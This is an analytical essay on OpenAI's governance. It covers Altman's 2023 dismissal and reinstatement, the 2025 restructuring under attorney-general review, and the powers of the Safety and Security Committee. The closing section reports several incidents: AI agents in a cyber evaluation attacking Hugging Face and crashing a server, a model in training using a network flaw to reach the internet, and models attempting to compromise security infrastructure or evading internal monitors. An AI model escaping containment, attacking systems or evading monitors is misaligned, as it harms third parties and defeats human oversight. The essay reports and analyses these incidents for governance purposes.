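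WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the directors acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to WilmerHale, the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and didn't foresee that it would destabilize the company.

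The firm also concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. This means that the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he lacked candour, but it doesn't establish whether they were right, and OpenAI has published no finding on that question. Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

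The finding about safety means only that the directors weren't reacting to a particular dangerous model. But part-time directors learn about dangerous models mainly from management, so they can't oversee safety if they can't believe the chief executive.

OpenAI never published the full findings, the interviews or the list of incidents that the lawyers examined, and there may be no full written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) refers to a report that the lawyers submitted, whereas OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings to the committee. The committee's independence is also open to question, because Taylor and Summers, who hired WilmerHale, had joined the board 17 days before the review began, under a deal that Altman proposed. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too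 far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The review is good evidence about how the board acted, where its findings match the testimony, but it is much weaker evidence that Altman deserved to stay.

### Legal authority and practical power

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale thought so, and so did David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had paid at least $300,000 as an expert. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. Microsoft's contracts gave it a part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialized its technology, but it had no formal role in governing the nonprofit, and the staff had no vote.

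The directors had to reinstate Altman themselves and agree to their own replacements, since nobody overruled them. Sutskever's widely reported change of mind wasn't enough to bring Altman back. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman were gone, so under ordinary majority voting at least two of the three independent directors must also have agreed.

The board could remove Altman from office, but it couldn't make people work for the chief executive it chose. His influence over the staff and his relationship with Nadella didn't depend on the office, and both survived the dismissal. In the terms used for the grades of use, the board validly exercised its strongest reserved power, but the dismissal didn't last.

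The directors had one other choice, which was to hold out and let the staff leave. Toner's remark to the executives suggests that she, at least, took this possibility seriously. An overseer prepared to see the company fail is hard to threaten. But letting it fail serves the mission only if the dangerous work stops too, and in 2023 it probably wouldn't have. Microsoft had the supercomputers, an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and a standing offer to the staff. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, the technology would not have disappeared, because "We have agency." Campbell's reason for signing the letter was a good one, since the likely result of a collapse was much the same people building much the same models inside an ordinary company with no nonprofit over it.

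### Three explanations of the reversal

The simplest explanation for Altman's reinstatement is that OpenAI couldn't function without its staff and Microsoft, and both wanted him back. Sutskever's account supports this. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (a last, desperate attempt) and, in testimony quoted by CTech, said that without it "the company would be destroyed". He also held OpenAI equity, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, but testified that he wasn't worried about losing it that weekend.

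Microsoft's computing power probably mattered more because it made the staff's threat to resign believable than because Microsoft could cut OpenAI off. Hundreds of researchers who want to build very large models can't easily do it at a start-up with no machines. Microsoft could give them jobs together, a licence to the work they had already done and the hardware to continue it. Without that offer, each employee would have had to weigh the risk of resigning alone. Reports of Nadella's testimony mention no threat to cut OpenAI off, and doing so would have hurt Microsoft badly. GeekWire quotes him describing Microsoft's "massive dependency on OpenAI", to which it had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams.

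Poor preparation may also explain why the dismissal didn't hold, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgement by someone who worked with them every day. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without securing her support for what would follow. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and Murati kept her agreement with it private, so the two insiders who had supplied the evidence weren't defending the decision to their colleagues.

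Part of this resulted from secrecy. The directors thought that Altman would use any warning to organize against them, and they may well have been right. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees after the dismissal to tell them there had been "an evil coup". If the board had told Microsoft on the Thursday, a campaign for Altman could have been under way by Friday morning. The board's clearest mistake was to keep withholding its reasons after the announcement from Nadella, the staff and Shear, the chief executive it had just appointed. The need for surprise could not justify this, because the dismissal was already public.

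The remaining possibility is that the case for dismissal was too weak. It relied heavily on one executive's account, Sutskever knew of no interviews with the other witnesses named in the memo, and WilmerHale didn't think Altman's conduct required his removal. But Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever have all since given broadly consistent evidence under oath. Their accounts aren't independent, because they talked to each other in 2023, but together they support the case more than anything the board had shown anyone at the time.

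A weak case can't directly explain the staff letter, because its signers had never seen the case. It might explain why the directors kept quiet, since if the four of them had held documents that would have convinced Microsoft, they would have had a strong reason to produce them by Saturday. They may also have been protecting Murati, because anyone who read the screenshots could have worked out that they came from her.

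The dismissal probably failed mainly because OpenAI depended on its staff and Microsoft, and the board's poor preparation made their pressure harder to resist. If the board had promptly given good reasons, some employees might not have signed the letter, and Murati might have stayed on the board's side. But the staff would still have had an interest in the share sale, and Microsoft would still have had an interest in keeping Altman. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella was already calling for changes to OpenAI's governance by the Monday. The weakness of the board's case seems to have mattered mostly because it left the board with little that it was able or willing to show people.

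### What a better prepared board could change

If dependence was decisive, most of the useful preparation has to happen years before a dismissal. The company would need more than one supplier of computing power, contracts that don't give a single investor both the technology and the means to run it, and several senior people whom the staff would follow. A board without these would do better to use milder powers, such as delaying a release, since few employees are likely to resign over them. The dependence explanation fits the drift view best.

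Poor preparation is much easier to fix. Outside lawyers can interview witnesses before the vote. A successor can agree to the job in advance, knowing why it is vacant. The main investor and the staff can receive a written explanation within an hour of the announcement. The designers' view depends on preparation of this kind being enough for a dismissal to hold, as does Anthropic's claim that its checks and balances make a repeat much harder.

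If the case against the chief executive was weak, the 2023 reversal corrected a mistake and provides little evidence about whether a well-founded dismissal would hold. The lesson is then that a board should complete a full inquiry and let the chief executive respond before dismissing him, even though this may give him time to organize support. Some inquiries would end with him keeping his job.

Evidence about Shear would best separate these explanations. He had asked the board for proof, and he welcomed Altman's return two days after his appointment. He wasn't a complete outsider, since he and Altman were both founders in the first group of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, in 2005. Even so, if the directors showed him the memo and it didn't persuade him, the case may well have been weak. If they refused to show it to him, they failed to communicate their case. If he found the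 memo convincing but concluded that the staff would leave anyway, dependence was decisive. WilmerHale's interview notes may contain the answer, along with the independent directors' reasons for giving in. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever in his deposition why those directors gave in, but the posted transcript records no reply.

Microsoft's internal plans could also show whether it would have kept supplying OpenAI under Shear, and at what point it would have stopped. Employees' messages from before Monday's job offer would show how many already meant to resign, and whether an explanation from the board would have changed their minds.

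## How OpenAI's change of structure was decided

Thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI's board, which no longer included most of the directors who had dismissed him, published a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The restructuring was completed ten months later, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI says its board decided to keep the nonprofit in control, while Delaware's attorney general says the board acted after prompting from two states.

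### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it thought it would need around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors had given only $137 million in cash, so OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and sold stakes in it to investors.

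OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. It negotiated a limit on returns with each investor, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps. With a cap of 20 times the investment, the same investor would keep $200 million and the nonprofit would get $1.3 billion.

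The caps may have been looser than they looked. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years, and a cap of 100 would reach about 620 after ten years.

The nonprofit's control was firmer. Its board had authority over the whole business, and investors and employees signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors therefore couldn't vote to end the nonprofit's control and could only decline to put in more money.

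### The plan to give up control

OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure. They said those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change soon.

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced its board's proposal to turn the for-profit company into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission,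 even though the structure existed to put the mission ahead of those interests.

The nonprofit's board held the reserved power and could have refused the plan, but the plan to give up that power was the board's own. Former employees objected but could not stop it. The Decoder reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, feared that a rich nonprofit with its own projects would leave the public benefit corporation free to become a "normal company". Jan Leike, who had left for Anthropic, thought the charitable projects were much less ambitious than making sure AGI benefits everyone.

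The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to obstruct the change, because both supervise charities and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After hearing that a conversion was coming, Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, opened a review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before OpenAI published the plan.

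### Musk's bid

In February 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. The board rejected the offer. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so Musk could not bypass the board by appealing to them.

Here the holder of a reserved power clearly refused a structural change, but the refusal is weak evidence of the board's independence because management didn't want Musk to own OpenAI either. OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a "gambit" meant to disrupt fundraising, and one of the headlines they cited reported that Musk would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan.

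Musk's bid made the December plan harder to carry out. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), press reports in January had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. A board that accepted $30 billion in shares and gave up control would have to explain why it had turned down more than three times as much in February. OpenAI's lawyers argued in May that the bid was irrelevant because control wasn't changing hands. Control wasn't changing hands by then, but when Musk made the offer, OpenAI's published plan was still for the nonprofit to give it up.

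The bid may also have given OpenAI's leaders a selfish reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. According to a Financial Times report from the same month, cited in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. If that report was accurate, OpenAI was discussing something like the eventual arrangement more than two months before announcing it, and protecting the mission wasn't the only motive.

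### The reversal of May 2025

In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A second group wrote to both attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the board wasn't legally free to adopt its own plan. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building AGI, and the nonprofit pursues that purpose mainly through its control over the company. The letter concluded that directors would breach their duty to the public by giving up that control, so even a unanimous board couldn't validly consent to it.

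OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May. The company would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. In the announcement, Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said "we made the decision" after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice wrote that the decision followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

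These accounts are compatible. Neither official had a vote on the nonprofit's board, so only the board could formally make the decision. But both officials could go to court, and the directors had to consider how a judge would react to a charity giving away control of one of the world's most valuable companies.

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the 9 April petition. They wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. The petition had described the December plan fairly accurately, and that plan was still in place on 9 April. OpenAI had only just withdrawn the proposal when its lawyers denied it.

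Despite the reversal, OpenAI dropped its caps on profit. In the same announcement, Altman told employees that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He argued that caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. This argument is reasonable if competition keeps profits down. But if one company does become dominant, the original reason for a cap will apply again, and OpenAI will not have a cap in place.

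### Negotiating the final terms

Control of a PBC also protected the mission less well than control of the old company had. Not For Private Gain pointed out in a second letter that the old company's managers had an overriding duty to the mission, which the PBC's directors by default would not have. Although the nonprofit would choose the directors, they would only have to balance the mission against other interests.

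Jennings spent the summer reviewing the new plan with her own lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. She wanted the safety mission to come before profit, the nonprofit to keep control, and the nonprofit to get a fair deal, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also had to agree terms. On 11 September, Taylor (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* and said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. He also promised that the mission would always guide safety decisions, which partly met the objection in the second letter.

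In a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dated 27 October, California Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit, and that its board approved them. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board approved it unanimously.

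Everyone who could veto the restructuring had therefore consented. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) distinguished Musk, who wanted to stop the restructuring, from the attorneys general, who wanted to change its terms. OpenAI could give the attorneys general much of what they asked for without losing the ordinary shares that investors wanted.

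### What the Foundation kept and gave up

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up far better off than it would have been under the December plan, but in most respects worse off than it was under the 2019 structure.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
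| Control of the company | Authority over the whole business | A minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the directors, can remove them, and must approve certain actions |
| Priority of the mission over profit | All decisions | None; directors balance the two | Safety and security decisions only |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

Whether the Foundation gained or lost financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the company pays out V in total, and the caps would have limited investors and employees to at most C. Leaving aside its small reported stake, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old rules, or nothing if V was below C. It now receives 0.26V if its share stays at 26%. The old rules would have given it more if V − C > 0.26V, which means V is more than about 1.35C.

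If C were $1 trillion, the break-even point would be $1.35 trillion. A company that paid out $800 billion would give the Foundation $208 billion now and would have given it almost nothing before. One that paid out $10 trillion would give it $2.6 trillion now, compared with $9 trillion under the caps. The Foundation has in effect given up part of its share of very large payouts for a much larger share of smaller ones. OpenAI hasn't published the caps, so outsiders don't know what C was, and rising caps would have made the old claim worth less every year.

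The warrant is meant to make up some of the difference. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the number grows with the price. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares that would be. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. The 26% stake already gives it such a reason to some extent, but the warrant rewards very fast growth in particular.

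The Foundation's control rests on its Class N stock. While it holds these shares, the company needs its prior written approval to do any of the following:

1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend the part of its charter that states the mission;
3. sell material assets, or agree to a merger or similar deal that the charter treats as a liquidation;
4. issue more Class N shares;
5. create other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with exceptions for some Class B shares, such as those it issues to make an acquisition;
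6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

Most of these protect the arrangement itself. The Foundation has no veto over prices, most products, lobbying, ordinary fundraising or contracts with customers. It has a direct say in the business only on safety and security, where its SSC can halt a release. On everything else, it has to rely on choosing the right directors.

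The list also doesn't stop the Foundation from giving up its Class N stock. California's agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, which was willing to give up control in 2024. However, the board must now give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to any material reduction in the Class N rights.

### Who else can remove a director

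The California agreement gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The second phrase deliberately omits "sole". Not For Private Gain reports that Article V of the company's charter also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

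The two-thirds vote needed to remove a director would be hard to reach. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, the others need about nine tenths of the remaining shares, which they can't reach without Microsoft. Even if they succeed, the Foundation chooses the replacement.

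New share issues make it slightly easier for the other stockholders to remove a director without the Foundation's support. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 22%, and the other stockholders would now need about 86% of the remaining votes. The power matters more as a warning than in use, because a director who is thinking of opposing nearly all of the investors knows that they could vote him out even if the Foundation is happy with him.

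The rule for dismissing the chief executive also changed. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) cites an analysis prepared for the trial by Schizer, Musk's expert witness, which found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman before the restructuring. Since October 2025, dismissing him has required two thirds of the company's non-employee directors.

The report says this made Altman harder to fire, but that isn't clear. The company's board had six non-employee directors at closing, and dismissal would have taken four of their votes. The nonprofit's board had eight members including Altman, so a majority was five, or four of seven if he didn't vote. Under the new rule, the three independent directors could have dismissed Altman in November 2023 without Sutskever, whose vote wouldn't have counted.

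More importantly, the company's board now decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. If the directors want to keep one whom the Foundation wants to dismiss, the Foundation must first replace enough of them. It can do this, but the fight would be slower and more public than the one in 2023.

### Whether the board or the states saved the nonprofit's control

The board arguably bargained well. It turned down an offer of $97.4 billion, and eight months later the nonprofit had shares worth about $130 billion and still chose the company's directors. Some of OpenAI's funding depended on a new structure, so keeping the 2019 company unchanged may not have been realistic. Investors got ordinary shares but not the right to elect the board. If the Financial Times was right, the directors were already considering special voting rights in February, before the campaigners wrote their letters.

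The evidence that the attorneys general saved the nonprofit's control is stronger. The only plan that the board published before May 2025 gave up that control, and the board changed course after Jennings had been investigating for nearly seven months. On the day the restructuring closed, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, again wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" as a result of discussions with the attorneys general. His statement in May is weaker evidence because he still needed their approval then, and the officials' own claims are weaker because officials like to take credit. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two agreements, including the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions.

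The larger stake is weaker evidence of good bargaining than it appears, because OpenAI's value was rising quickly. The reported $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation, so the Foundation's share grew much less than the dollar value of its stake. Jennings's office, with its own adviser, was also pressing for a fair price. It's hard to say who inside OpenAI was bargaining for the nonprofit, since nearly all of the nonprofit's directors were also about to join the company's new board.

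Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen goes further, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) on the grounds that there is no evidence it ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, although the attempt failed. Not For Private Gain seems fairer in judging the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

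This episode fits poorly with the designers' view. The holder used its power over structural change only after trying to sign most of that power away, apparently because investors wanted it to. That is close to what the drift view predicts. Public enforcement of charity law, which doesn't depend on investors' money, stopped the attempt. If board minutes from January to May 2025 show that the directors had already decided to keep control before either attorney general pressed them, the board deserves much more of the credit.

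### The planned share offering

Ordinary shares also made it easier for OpenAI to go public. On 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own filing, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a share offering. It hadn't decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market* cited people who thought it could list as soon as the autumn. According to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, companies typically list six to nine months after such a filing, which would mean December 2026 to March 2027. In September, Not For Private Gain described the offering as reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

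Musk's lawsuit is a smaller obstacle than it was. The court found that he had sued too late, although his lawyer plans to appeal.

California's agreement doesn't end the Class N rights when OpenAI goes public. The rights last as long as the Foundation keeps the shares, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Investors also put money into OpenAI in March 2026 even though the Foundation appoints its board. The rights could therefore survive a listing, but OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed that they will. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this in its first annual report on the mission.

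The Foundation's financial stake is more exposed. New shares will dilute it further and weaken the Foundation's ability to resist a two-thirds vote. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake. It hasn't said whether its own contribution would be new shares, which would dilute everyone, or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's.

OpenAI will certainly need more money. It told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030. If large investors demand weaker Class N rights in return for funding, the Foundation's directors will have to decide whether to agree, as they did in 2024. This time they would have to tell California's attorney general three weeks before agreeing.

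## What OpenAI's safety committee has done with its powers

The OpenAI Foundation exercises its authority over safety and security through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In the months after the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified about its work, OpenAI had a serious security incident, paused training twice and released its first model with what it calls Critical cyber capabilities. It is much harder to find out what part the committee played in those events.

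### What the committee may do

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent oversight committee of the board that September, with Kolter in the chair. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out its present powers:

1. Oversight. The committee reviews the company's safety and security "processes and practices" in both developing and deploying models.
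2. Approval. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
3. Mitigation. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
4. Access. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives whatever its directors receive on safety.

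The strongest of these powers is the power to halt a release that the thresholds allow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets the capability thresholds at which extra safeguards are needed. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them. The SSC oversees the leadership's decisions. Under the California agreement, it can apply a stricter standard than management's, which adds much more than just checking that managers followed their own policy.

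The committee can probably stop a training run, though this is less clear. The clause on halting mentions only releases, but the committee's oversight includes development, and its approval right covers the company's actions on safety and security generally. This matters because the worst incident of 2026 happened during a test of models, before any release.

The mission-only rule for safety and security decisions applies to the company's directors and SSC members, but not to the managers and engineers who make most day-to-day safety decisions.

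The mission is also too broad to settle many cases. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI's professed duty to humanity with very similar promises from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose a director wants to release a model that is good at hacking. Under the rule, the director can't argue that the model will earn money, but can argue that defenders need it to find security flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes this second argument for such models. An outsider can't tell which argument persuaded the director.

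### The unpublished documents

OpenAI hasn't published the two documents that define the committee's powers. One is a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the committee's new role. It lists the committee's powers, and the California agreement quotes only part of one sentence from it. The other is the contract that contains the approval right. OpenAI had to give California's attorney general a copy, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company hasn't told the public anything about it, including whether it is still in force.

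The approval contract is the more important of the two. The public agreement describes the right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but that earlier practice isn't public either. OpenAI's own descriptions vary. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases", and on the page about its structure it describes the committee's role as "providing governance". Under oversight alone, a company may be able to act first and report afterwards instead of waiting for approval.

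OpenAI also hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Both the approval right and the mission-only rule depend on that phrase, so a narrow reading would limit both without an amendment to the agreement.

### Kolter's two delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that this had ended up delaying the model too.

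This is the best evidence that the committee works between crises. It describes two delays that fit the third grade of use listed earlier, and a larger number of requests for information that turned into delays. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely examines important models before release.

Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, found no details of when or why the committee used these powers. The committee gained its oversight role in September 2024, so it probably made both requests in the twenty months between then and Kolter's testimony. Neither can have been a response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came after his testimony.

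Two plausible occasions for the committee's requests in that period are June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching the High level of capability in biology, and February 2026, when the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. No public evidence connects the requests to either. If both requests came before the restructuring in October 2025, we can't learn from them how the new contract works.

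It is also unknown how much the delay disrupted OpenAI's plans. If the committee asked for three more days because a test result was missing, most managers would have agreed, and many would have waited anyway. If it held back a finished model for six weeks while a competitor launched one, that would be close to what critics of these structures think overseers can't do. Kolter's statement that there was no pushback fits a short delay more easily, since people rarely fight over three days, though a lack of pushback against a long one would be impressive.

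Evidence that the nonprofit was active was useful to OpenAI in that lawsuit. But Kolter was under oath and gave a specific number that the company's records could contradict, so the two delays very likely happened. They are also roughly what one would expect under the quiet-owner view from a committee that managers take seriously but sometimes misjudge.

### Who made the decisions of 2026

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that plainly concerned safety, and one, a contract with the Pentagon, that arguably did.

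| Decision | Who took it, on the public record | The committee's stated part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with the Pentagon | The company | Not disclosed |
| Continuing the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, June and July | Staff | None before the attack; oversight of the investigation afterwards |
| Pause in training, announced 18 August | The company | None in the announcement |
| Designating GPT-6 Astra as Critical and releasing it, 1 and 3 September | The company | None in the announcements |
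| Pause in training after an incident on 20 September | The company | None specific to the decision |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | None specific to the decision |

OpenAI's announcements use "we" without identifying who made the decisions, so the record shows only that "the company" made them. Management most likely did, since the *Preparedness Framework* gives such decisions to OpenAI's leadership.

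Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed the Pentagon contract or had any input into it. A sale to a customer isn't among the six actions that need the Foundation's written approval, so the Foundation had a formal say only if the contract counted as a safety and security matter. There is a good case that it did, because a military customer may use a model in ways that nobody considered when reviewing it for general release. But if OpenAI regarded the contract as an ordinary sale, it didn't need the committee's approval.

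**The attack on Hugging Face.** OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, employees traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend. The committee's first known involvement came after the attack, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. Again, there is no public indication of who made the decision.

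Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this episode. That rating may be stronger than the evidence supports. The rule applies to directors, and no public evidence shows that a director made any of these choices. If none did, OpenAI may have followed the rule while leaving some of its most consequential safety decisions to people the rule doesn't cover. That would be a serious weakness in the agreement that compliance could not fix.

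OpenAI has since concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. That is somewhat reassuring about the products, but it also means that OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its released models than in its own testing. A committee that worked mainly through final reviews before release would have been examining the safer of the two.

**The August pause.** After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company reported "great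 cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

So this restraint cost real money. To show that managers were anticipating the committee's reaction, we would also need documents from the time in which managers mention the committee, and those are missing. OpenAI had other reasons to stop, too. A second attack would have been disastrous for it, Hugging Face had gone to the police, and the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level.

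OpenAI did say who can stop a run in an emergency. If monitoring raises the most urgent kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Giving this job to staff is sensible, because a committee of part-time directors can't respond in half an hour. The committee could much more easily decide when it is safe to restart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It would be useful to know whether the committee had to agree that those requirements were sufficient.

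On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to permit release under the framework, and it released the model two days later. The committee has the power to halt a release even when the framework's thresholds permit it, and that power exists for decisions like this one.

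There were reasonable arguments on both sides. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of them when OpenAI ran it without production safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version specified no safeguards for such models. OpenAI gave Astra that designation without first updating the framework.

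A careful committee could have approved the release on this evidence. It could also have asked for the updated framework first, a modest condition. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The committee may have asked for some of that delay, though the announcements don't attribute any of it to the committee.

On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report based on the company's own account. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

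The simplest version of the drift view doesn't easily explain these decisions, because a company that badly needed money gave up time in a close race. But the drift view is about overseers, and managers could have stopped for their own reasons after two embarrassing failures in three months.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) comes closest to giving the committee a role in such decisions. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the SSC. Because of the word "may", this would be true whether the committee examined all of these decisions or none. If OpenAI needed the committee's approval, it would probably say that at least some determinations must go to the committee.

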